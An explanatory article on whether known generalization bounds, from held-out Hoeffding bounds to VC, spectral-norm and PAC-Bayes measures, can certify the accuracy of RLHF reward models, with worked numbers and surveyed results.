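# Can any known generalization bound certify how a reward model behaves?

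## What would a guarantee about a reward model have to say?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. A higher score is meant to indicate a better response. Developers train the reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then use its scores to train a second AI model, the policy, or to filter that model's output. The best-known procedure of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success. For example, most people can say which of two answers is more tactful, even if few could define what makes an answer tactful. The scores are supposed to estimate a true reward that nobody directly observes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accordingly calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

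A generalization bound is a theorem that limits, with a stated probability, how badly a trained network can do on unseen data. Whether any such bound can certify a reward model depends on what the certificate would have to guarantee, which depends on how people build and use reward models.

### Learning from comparisons

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one a person judged better. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which both responses come from the reference policy, a language model that has learned to imitate example answers but has not yet been trained against a reward. The reward model is usually a language model too, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single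 number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential case, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and comparison data on 33,000 prompts.

To turn scores into predictions about people, developers normally use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers response *a* to response *b*, given prompt *x*, depend only on the difference between the two scores:

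$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under this formula, which amounts to minimising the average of the logistic loss,

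$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,a_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training with this loss as logistic regression on reward differences. It cautions that the Bradley–Terry model is popular because it gives a simple loss, and that people's preferences vary for reasons the model leaves out.

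Since the loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, one can add 5 to every score for one prompt and subtract 3 from every score for another without changing any predicted probability. The comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. (InstructGPT's developers set the overall level by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.) The constants don't matter when choosing among responses to the same prompt. But a theorem limiting the error of the score itself needs more than comparisons, because someone must first choose the constants.

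### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective, averaged over prompts, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution of responses lies from the reference policy's, and β sets the price of moving away. The penalty is there to keep the policy close to the kind of response on which the reward model learned.

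Best-of-n selection draws *n* responses to each prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which apply extra computation to a query, often use related techniques.

Under either method, a response reaches the user because the reward model scored it highly. Responses the model overrates are therefore more likely to reach the user than ones it underrates, so its average accuracy on responses sampled without regard to score may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the ones users see.

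### Risk and the generalization gap

A generalization bound requires a numerical measure of how wrong a model is. For a reward model, the natural choice is to count an error whenever the model scores the response the labeller rejected above the one they preferred. The risk is the probability of an error on a new pair from the data distribution, and the empirical risk is the fraction of pairs in a sample that the model gets wrong. The generalization gap is the risk minus the empirical risk on the training set. Most theorems about the gap assume that the pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and none carries information about the others.

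Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives a small example of how wide the gap between empirical risk and risk can be. A rule predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. If the rule memorises the answers for half of the student body, its empirical risk on those students is zero, but its predictions for the rest are no better than guesses, so its risk is about one quarter at best. A network with billions of parameters and tens of thousands of prompts has ample capacity to memorise in the same way. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data when its developers shuffled all the comparisons together.

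A bound on the risk comes with a confidence level, 1 − δ, which is the probability of drawing a sample for which the bound holds. A valid bound can still be vacuous, meaning that it guarantees performance no better than guessing.

### The held-out bound

The simplest guarantee needs no theory of neural networks. Suppose we hold out *m* labelled pairs and use them neither to train the reward model nor to choose it over its rivals. Let Z_i be 1 if the finished model errs on pair *i* and 0 otherwise, and let R be the model's risk and R̂ the average of the Z_i. Because the model is fixed before it is tested on these pairs, the Z_i behave like independent flips of a coin that comes up 1 with probability R. The danger is that R̂ falls well below R by chance.

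Hoeffding's inequality limits that danger. Its proof starts from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative random quantity exceeds a level *t* with probability at most its mean divided by *t*. Applied to an exponential, this gives, for any λ > 0,

$$P(R - \hat R \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda m \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\lambda \sum_i (R - Z_i)}\Big]$$

Because the pairs are independent, the expectation splits into a product of *m* factors. Each Z_i lies between 0 and 1, and a lemma of Hoeffding's shows that each factor is then at most e^{λ²/8}. The right-hand side becomes e^{mλ²/8 − λmε}. It is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^{−2mε²}. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε yields the held-out bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

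$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 10,000 fresh pairs and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0122, so a reward model that errs on 30% of those pairs has a true error of at most about 31.2%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the training method. Cutting the chance of failure from one in twenty to one in a million only widens the margin from 1.2 to 2.6 points, but narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point at 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million pairs. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) credits Langford with a sharper version, which replaces Hoeffding's approximation with the exact binomial distribution and reduces the margin in this example to about 0.8 points.

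The bound depends on two conditions. The first is that the evaluation data are fresh, meaning that they played no part in training or choosing the model. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves the bound for an arbitrary fixed classifier and then substitutes the trained network, which is legitimate only because the held-out data are independent of the training data. The argument fails on the training pairs themselves, so *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) treats the same formula as a diagnostic, with no automatic guarantee, when one sample is used for both fitting and evaluation. Seldin points out that selection can also bias a test score. If a team tests two models on the same test set and keeps the winner, the winner's score is no longer an unbiased estimate.

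The other condition is independence, which preference data can violate. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes comparisons within one labelling task as "very correlated". Ten thousand pairs from rankings of nine would come from about 278 prompts. If each prompt is conservatively counted as one observation, the margin grows from 1.2 points to 7.3.

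### Three claims of rising strength

"The reward model is accurate" can mean several things, and certifying one of them may do little to certify another.

1. The reward model agrees with labellers on data like its training data.
2. It agrees with labellers on the outputs of the optimised policy.
3. The policy trained on it earns high true reward.

The held-out bound certifies agreement on familiar data, meaning data with similar labellers as well as similar text. In the InstructGPT experiments, reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted the preferences of a fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. A bound shouldn't be expected to certify near-zero error either, because those labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If they judged independently, no scorer could match an individual labeller on more than about 84%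 of pairs.

A reward model that agrees with human preferences on the reference policy's responses need not agree with them on the outputs of the policy being trained, and Ackermann and colleagues explain why. A network that cannot reproduce human preferences exactly must make errors somewhere. Training picks the parameters with the least error on the reference policy's responses, but as the policy changes, these are generally no longer the parameters with the least error on its outputs. Even unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's responses would not fix this.

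Accuracy is linked even more loosely to a good policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested over a hundred reward models in *RewardBench 2* and found that using the benchmark's top scorer does not ensure a good policy after RLHF. Performance can drop markedly when the reward model and the policy descend from different base models. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to policies with similar average performance across 12 simulated control tasks. A mediocre reward model can therefore sometimes train a decent policy, so the later claims do not strictly include the earlier ones. Still, each claim would be more useful than the one before it to someone deciding whether to deploy the policy, and harder to establish.

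### Four tests for a certificate

A certificate should first of all beat guessing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives an error limit above 100% as its example of a vacuous bound, but for preference pairs the bar is higher, because a coin flip already achieves 50%. The threshold moves with the task. Malik and colleagues' benchmark mostly asks a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing is right only 25% of the time, and an error limit of 60% would carry real information there. (The best model in their 2025 comparison scored 84.1% overall.)

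The guarantee should also apply to the model that people actually use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) objects that earlier bounds for large language models apply only to quantised or compressed versions of the networks. PAC-Bayes bounds typically cover the average of many randomly drawn networks. A guarantee for a model similar to the deployed reward model is useful only if someone can also limit how much the two differ. The held-out bound avoids this problem because it applies to the same network that was tested.

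The guarantee also has to hold on the distribution where the model is used. Seldin states that the standard bounds assume new samples come from the same distribution as the old ones, and that the results are invalid if they do not. His example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Reward models face this mismatch by design, because optimisation is meant to change what the policy writes. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) therefore uses separate distributions for the reward model's training data and the policy's responses, and allows the prompts to differ as well.

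Finally, the bound should limit the quantity that people care about. A low rate of disagreement with labellers is welcome, but a developer wants to rule out a policy that does badly by the true reward, including overoptimization, the stage at which raising the score lowers the true reward. Even when a theorem bounds the right quantity, it can be impossible to calculate the bound's value. Tang and colleagues bound the damage from a faulty reward model with an expression that includes its mean squared error against the true reward on the training distribution, and they concede that this error typically can't be observed directly from preference labels.

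## Why do bounds based on network size or weight norms say nothing about large networks?

The held-out bound works because developers finish the reward model before they test it. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the pairs used in training, because the model was fitted to them. But fresh labels cost money, and every developer already has a record of how the model did on its training set. Learning theorists have spent some fifty years trying to bound the risk from that record alone.

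The classical repair is uniform convergence. The theorem covers every network that training could have produced, and shows that risk and empirical risk are close for all of them at once. Whichever network training picks, the guarantee then applies to it. Take *K* candidate networks, listed before anyone sees the data, and *n* independent training pairs. For each candidate, the chance that the risk exceeds the empirical risk by ε or more is at most e^{−2nε²}. The chance that this happens to at least one candidate is at most *K* times as large. Setting that product equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all *K* networks together,

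$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The only change from the held-out bound is ln *K*, the price of not knowing in advance which network training will choose.

### Counting what a network could learn

InstructGPT's reward model, for example, has 6 billion parameters. If each takes 16 bits, there are 2 to the power of 96 billion possible networks, and ln *K* is about 67 billion. The 33,000 prompts yielded at most 36 pairs each, or 1.19 million in total. Even if all the pairs were independent, the square root would be about 167. At best, the theorem would then limit the error rate to about 16,700%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

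One might blame the crude counting. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a subtler measure, which also works when the weights are real numbers and *K* is infinite. A class of classifiers shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling them yes or no, some member of the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension *d* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the rules "yes above some threshold" on a line have VC dimension 1. They can label a single point either way, but no threshold gives yes to the lower of two points and no to the higher. The corresponding guarantee, in the form that Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) use in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, needs a sample of size

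$$n \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

to keep the gap below ε for every member of the class, where *C* is a universal constant.

For a reward model, *d* is roughly the number of parameters *W* times the number of layers *L*, up to logarithmic factors. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) puts *d* between constant multiples of *WL* log(*W/L*) and *WL* log *W* for networks built from piecewise linear units such as ReLUs. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove an upper bound of order *LW* log(*TW*) for inputs of *T* tokens, and a lower bound that nearly matches it, in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*. The proof of the upper bound uses the fact that the output is a polynomial in the weights once we fix which units are active and which positions each attention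 head selects. Warren's theorem limits how many patterns of signs a collection of polynomials can produce, and therefore how many labellings of *N* inputs the network can realise. Shattering *N* inputs requires all 2^N labellings, so this also limits how large *N* can be.

With 6 billion parameters, 32 layers and 2,000 tokens, and all unknown constants set to one, *d* is about 6 trillion. The guaranteed gap on 1.19 million pairs is then about 2,200. Replacing *d* by the bare parameter count still leaves a gap of 71, and shrinking that to ten percentage points would take 600 billion pairs. (A comparison runs the same weights on two responses, which should hardly affect the estimate.)

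Yang and colleagues assume hard attention, in which each head uses only the highest-scoring positions, but real models use softmax attention, which blends all positions. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that the dimension is also finite for softmax attention, but their upper bound grows with the fourth power of the input length. A sharper calculation of *d* won't make the guarantee useful, because the lower bounds already put *d* far above the number of pairs.

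### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether training leaves most of this capacity unused. They replaced the labels in standard image datasets with random ones, which left no relationship between images and labels to learn, and trained the same networks with the same settings. The table gives their results on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten categories, without weight decay or data augmentation.

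| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with a million images and a thousand categories, Inception reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for the task. The networks also memorised the labels when noise replaced the images. Regularization, which penalises or restricts complex solutions, made less difference than textbooks suggest. Inception still fitted about 90% of the random ImageNet labels with its regularizers on, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random CIFAR10 labels.

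A bound on the gap that depends only on the architecture, the images and the sample size must have the same value for both Inception runs. The gap on random labels was about 90 points, so a valid bound must be at least that large for both runs. Such a bound therefore can't explain why the gap on true labels was only 14 points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point in reverse, arguing that if the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, random labels would have produced high training error.

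Rademacher complexity, the other standard measure of capacity, comes close to being this experiment written as a formula. For inputs x₁ to x_n and fair coin flips σ_i equal to +1 or −1, it is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\Big]$$

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best member of the class can match random labels on the actual inputs. Bounds based on it add a multiple of this number to the empirical risk. If the class can match any labels, the number is 1 and the bound is useless. Zhang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to uniform stability, which measures how much a trained network's loss can change when one training example changes. As usually defined, uniform stability ignores the distribution of the labels, so it cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones.

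The equivalent test for preference pairs would assign each preference by coin flip. A reward model that memorised those labels would have a 50-point gap between training and test accuracy, enough to make any bound that ignores the labels vacuous.

### Products of layer norms

This argument doesn't apply to bounds that use the trained weights, which differ between the two runs. Such bounds usually depend on the weights' overall size, or norm, rather than their number. The norm alone means little, because dividing all the weights by the same number shrinks it without changing any classification, as *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) points out. Theorists therefore compare the norm with the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score. For a preference pair, the margin is the preferred response's score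 minus the other response's score.

The best-known result of this kind comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every margin γ > 0 and every network with weight matrices A₁ to A_L,

$$R \;\le\; \hat R_\gamma + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\, C_A}{\gamma\, n}\ln h + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

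$$C_A = \Big(\prod_i \rho_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i (q_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

R̂_γ is the fraction of training examples with a margin of γ or less. ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs, *h* is the largest layer width, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The spectral norm s_i is the most that layer *i*'s matrix A_i can stretch any vector, and ρ_i is the corresponding limit for the layer's nonlinearity (1 for a ReLU). The distance q_i between A_i and a reference matrix M_i chosen in advance is the sum of the lengths of the rows of A_i − M_i.

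The product in the first factor makes the bound very large for deep networks because it allows for an input that every layer stretches as much as it can, even if no real input behaves that way. If each of 32 layers can double the length of a vector, the product exceeds 4 billion, and at a factor of 1.5 it is still about 430,000. Large margins offset some of this growth, but they reflect the network's behavior on actual data rather than the worst case. Neyshabur and colleagues note that exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable for norm-based capacity without further conditions on the weights, so the growth is not just an artifact of the proof.

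The theorem applies to networks that alternate weight matrices with fixed nonlinearities, which excludes attention layers. Norm-based bounds for transformers exist, but according to Yang and colleagues, one grows exponentially with depth, and another grows only logarithmically with the norms but with the square of the number of parameters.

Still, in Bartlett and colleagues' experiments with AlexNet, the product of spectral norms rose and fell with the generalization gap, and networks trained on random labels had much worse normalised margins. These measures may help to rank trained networks, but they don't provide a certificate for any of them.

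### Bounds that grow with the training set

More training data should lower both a network's actual error and the bound on that error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained five-layer networks on different amounts of data from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its training examples correctly by a margin of 10.

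As the number of training examples n increased, test error fell in proportion to n^{−0.43}, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the weights' distance from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^{0.4}. As a result, the spectral-norm bounds rose at least as fast as n^{0.68}. With ten times as much data, test error drops to about 37% of its former value while the bound becomes nearly five times as large. These runs updated the weights after every example, and the bounds behave better with larger batches. Still, a bound that can rise as test error falls is a poor basis for a certificate, even if its constants are made smaller.

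Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any other norm could help, and built a case in which none can. The classifier is linear. A few coordinates of each input carry the signal and equal 2*y***u**, where *y* is the label (+1 or −1) and **u** is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other *D* coordinates are Gaussian noise with a total squared length of about 32, and *D* is much larger than *n*. Training starts from zero and takes one gradient step per example. The learned weights on the signal coordinates are 2*n***u**. On the noise coordinates, they are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

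On a new input, the signal contributes 4 in favour of the correct label. The noise is nearly at right angles to the learned weights and contributes almost nothing, so test error is tiny. On a training input, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds about 32. If the sign of the noise is flipped in every training example, the signal still contributes 4 but the noise contributes about −32, so the classifier gets all of these examples wrong.

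Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the flipped dataset is as likely to arise as the original. Uniform convergence requires risk and empirical risk to be close for every classifier in the class on all but a fraction δ of datasets, and the excluded datasets must be the same for every classifier. Each classifier has its own bad dataset, and excluding all of these would exceed δ. At least one classifier therefore has risk at most ε but empirical risk 1 on a dataset that was not excluded, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with test error below ε. The same failure appeared in a ReLU network trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres.

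The argument covers only two-sided bounds and leaves open whether explicit regularization would help. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) later found settings where uniform convergence fails and regularization does not prevent the overfitting. Other work has made parts of the method usable. Negrea and colleagues apply uniform convergence to a simplified surrogate for the trained classifier and bound the difference between the two separately. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) considers only predictors with zero training error on the sample at hand, which excludes the flipped dataset because the classifier fails on it. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends that approach to a broad range of linear regression problems with Gaussian data. These results show that blanket pessimism about uniform convergence was unwarranted, but none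 of them gives a numerical bound for a large language model.

### Can any formula be tight everywhere?

Uniform convergence is only one way to prove a bound. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers bounds proved by any method and distinguishes them only by what they take as input. One kind of formula takes the training set and the trained network and returns an estimate of the network's risk. The paper calls a class of networks estimable with accuracy ε if some such formula comes within ε of the true risk, with high probability, for every training algorithm and every realizable distribution. A distribution is realizable if some network in the class makes no errors on it. For realizable distributions, a bound that is tight in all cases exists exactly when the class is estimable.

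A class of VC dimension *d* is provably not estimable to better than about 1/8 when the training set has at most *d*/2 examples.

1. Take *d* inputs that the class shatters, make them equally likely, and label them by coin flips. At least *d* − *n* of them never appear in the training set.
2. Imagine an algorithm that happens to favour the true labelling and returns it. Its risk is 0.
3. Imagine another algorithm that returns a random labelling consistent with the training set. It is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its risk is at least about (*d* − *n*)/2*d*.
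4. Averaged over the coin flips, the training set and the returned labelling have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases. The formula has no way to tell them apart.
5. Any estimate must therefore miss by at least half the difference, (*d* − *n*)/4*d*, in one case or the other. At *n* = *d*/2 this is 1/8, and it approaches 1/4 when *d* is far larger than *n*.

Gastpar and colleagues show that letting the formula depend on the training algorithm as well leads to a trade-off. Suppose the class is too rich for any algorithm to learn all of it from *n* examples. We can divide it into a part the algorithm learns well and a remainder that often produces similar-looking training sets. When the true function is in the remainder, the algorithm may still return one from the first part, and the mistake can't be detected from the sample. The better the algorithm does on the first part, the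 less accurately any formula can estimate its risk across the whole class.

A parity function, for example, computes whether the number of ones in a fixed subset of the input bits is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so an algorithm that returns one has a risk of either 0 or 1/2. For algorithms that favour a suitable subset of parities and have fewer examples than input bits, every formula misses the true risk by at least 1/4 with a probability of at least 14%, or 32% if the algorithm is deterministic and has at least six examples. A constant estimate of 1/4 is never off by more than 1/4. Neural networks can represent parities, and some specially designed networks provably learn suitable subsets of them by gradient descent.

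*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler illustration. An algorithm records more than 2^n yes-or-no features for each of *n* examples and selects the feature that is most often "yes". One feature is always "yes" and the rest are coin flips. There is a fair chance that exactly one of the coin-flip features also comes up "yes" in all *n* examples. The sample then cannot show whether the selected feature's true rate of "yes" is 100% or 50%.

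### The replies

All these results concern formulas that must be accurate for every distribution in a broad collection, so they do not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network on natural data. In step 1 above, the labels of unseen inputs are unrelated to the labels of seen ones, whereas training a reward model relies on human preferences about seen inputs helping to predict preferences about unseen ones. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) similarly distinguishes what a whole learning problem requires from what explains how one algorithm generalizes on one distribution.

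Gastpar and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that one can dispute which published bounds their theorems cover and whether tightness everywhere matters. They advise stating which distributions or algorithms a bound is meant for. In a follow-up, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), they prove that algorithms whose loss is sufficiently stable do have tight bounds. Feldman and colleagues add a positive case, in which a predictor combines a simple base classifier with memorised exceptions. Its error can be estimated from the training sample if the base class has a VC dimension much smaller than *n*.

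The theorems don't apply to bounds computed with held-out data, because those bounds use information beyond the training set and the network. Gastpar and colleagues regard a validation set as a mere measurement that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes. That is a fair complaint from a theorist, but a developer can use a certificate without knowing why the algorithm generalizes.

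### A fine-tuned reward model

Most of these problems also apply to reward models when preference training can change every weight. The VC and finite-class calculations above used a real reward model's size. Noisy labels do not weaken the impossibility results, because a formula that fails on realizable distributions also fails on any larger collection that contains them. Fine-tuning helps somewhat with the spectral-norm bound, because the pretrained weights can serve as the reference matrices M_i. If training moves the weights only slightly, the second factor of C_A becomes small, but the first factor is still the product of the full norms of all the layers.

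The more specific constructions apply less clearly to reward models. Nagarajan and Kolter's networks fitted nearly all of their training data, but a reward model trained for only one pass over noisy preferences may fit much less of its own. No one in this line of work has shown that reward-model training favours a class of functions with the properties the trade-off theorem needs. A short run from a pretrained model might even be stable enough to have a tight bound, but someone would have to prove that for the specific training procedure.

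The finite-class bound depends on how many models preference training can choose from, which can be far fewer than the whole network could represent. Suppose a developer freezes a pretrained model that has never seen the preference data and trains only a final layer of 4,096 weights, each stored in 16 bits. Then ln *K* falls from 67 billion to about 45,000. With 1.19 million independent pairs, the margin would be about 14 percentage points, so a reward model with 30% training error would have a guaranteed error of at most 44%, which is better than random guessing. But counting each of the 33,000 prompts as one observation raises the margin to 83 points and makes the bound vacuous again.

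## Which measures predict how well a trained network will do?

An upper bound of 16,700% on an error rate certifies nothing, since an error rate can't exceed 100%, but it might still be useful for comparing models. Suppose a developer has trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, and the bound is lower for the models that do better on new pairs. The developer could then use the bound to choose among them without paying for new labels, and its formula would probably include a quantity that matters for generalization.

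A generalization measure is a number, computed from a trained network and its training data, that should be higher for networks with a larger generalization gap. Some measures are bounds with their constants removed, and others are based only on observation. Removing the constants doesn't change how a measure ranks networks, because multiplying every value by a thousand leaves the order unchanged. But a measure provides only a ranking. Turning even a perfect ranking into an error limit would require measuring the actual gap for some of the networks, which takes held-out labels.

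### The ranking test

The usual score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares networks two at a time. A pair counts +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap, and τ is the average over all pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking −1, and a random ranking about 0. Here is an invented example with four networks.

| Network | Gap (points) | Measure |
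|---|---|---|
| Shallow, low learning rate | 14 | 9 |
| Shallow, high learning rate | 12 | 10 |
| Deep, low learning rate | 8 | 3 |
| Deep, high learning rate | 6 | 4 |

The measure gets four of the six pairs right and two wrong, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The positive score comes entirely from depth. When two networks differ only in learning rate, the measure always puts them in the wrong order.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, introduced a second score, the granulated coefficient Ψ, to expose this. It compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as depth or learning rate). To get Ψ, one computes τ within each such group of networks, averages the results for each hyperparameter, and then averages across hyperparameters. In the example, the measure scores +1 for depth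 and −1 for learning rate, so Ψ is 0.

A measure can correlate with the gap only because a hyperparameter changes both. In Jiang and colleagues' data, a measure that identified depth perfectly and otherwise guessed would have an overall τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11, because success on one of the seven hyperparameters can contribute at most a seventh of Ψ. Ψ only partly protects against this problem, since the one hyperparameter that varies within each group may still change both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues call Ψ only a small step towards establishing causes.

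### Ten thousand image classifiers

Their main study used 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training more than 10,000 networks in total. They tested 40 measures on these networks.

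All runs stopped at the same training loss. If they had stopped after a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap. Nearly all the networks exceeded 99% training accuracy, yet their gaps varied widely.

| Measure | Overall τ | Granulated Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
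| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Original PAC-Bayes measure | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| True gap plus noise of 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 |

The spectral bound put about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. In Bartlett and colleagues' experiments with AlexNet, the product of spectral norms tracked the generalization gap, but here the correlation was negative for all seven hyperparameters. For example, more dropout usually shrinks the gap, but here it was associated with larger norms. A developer could reverse the ranking, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the reversed ranking to hold elsewhere.

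VC dimension did badly because it grows with depth, while the deeper networks in this pool had smaller generalization gaps. It also changes only with depth and width, so it can't predict the effect of the other five hyperparameters.

The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from an input to an output, then adds up the products for all routes. It was positively correlated with the gap for all seven hyperparameters. The last two measures in the table before the noisy versions of the true gap both depend on how far one can disturb the weights before training error reaches 10%. The PAC-Bayes measure uses random disturbances and compares their size with the overall norm of the weights. Magnitude-aware sharpness uses the most damaging disturbance and scales it to the size of each weight.

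Magnitude-aware sharpness was the best of these, ordering about 74% of pairs correctly. It beat the true gap with two points of random noise added on the granulated score, but fell well short of that benchmark overall. Its correlation was 0.82 for depth comparisons but only 0.15 for dropout comparisons. Jiang and colleagues point out that they studied fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets, which do not reflect the models companies deploy.

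### Failures hidden by an average

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to the averaging in Ψ. They still changed one hyperparameter at a time but scored each change separately. For a given change, say from three layers to four with everything else fixed, they trained ten networks with different random seeds at each setting and compared all 100 pairings between the two settings. The sign-error is the share of comparisons in which the measure moved in the opposite direction to the gap. A measure's robust score is its highest sign-error over all the changes.

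They computed 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks and compared more than 1.6 million pairs. Every measure mispredicted the effect of at least one change on all seeds. An average can conceal this, because the best Ψ in the table above, 0.516, corresponds to an average sign-error of 24%, which could mean that the measure is mildly unreliable everywhere or that it fails completely in a quarter of cases.

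The breakdown by hyperparameter was more varied.

- Most measures correctly fell when the training set grew, but some based on weight norms rose, mostly in small, shallow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same fault in a study designed to look for it.
- Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.
- Depth defeated most measures. One PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well when networks went from three layers to four and failed completely from four to five.
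- Width was hard to test at all. Of 4,000 changes in width, only 328 altered the gap by more than the noise in the experiment.

The last finding also casts some doubt on the earlier study, which did not filter out such noise. Both studies found that path norms and PAC-Bayes flatness did reasonably well on average and that spectral measures did poorly, though their results aren't directly comparable because the networks and hyperparameter ranges differed.

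A measure can also predict the generalization gap without directly influencing it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that picks the shortest weight vector separating the training examples by a fixed margin. One bound on its risk is proportional to the length of that vector. Doubling the vector after training doubles the bound but doesn't change the risk. The length is informative only because of how the algorithm chose the vector, so it can stop being informative if the algorithm changes.

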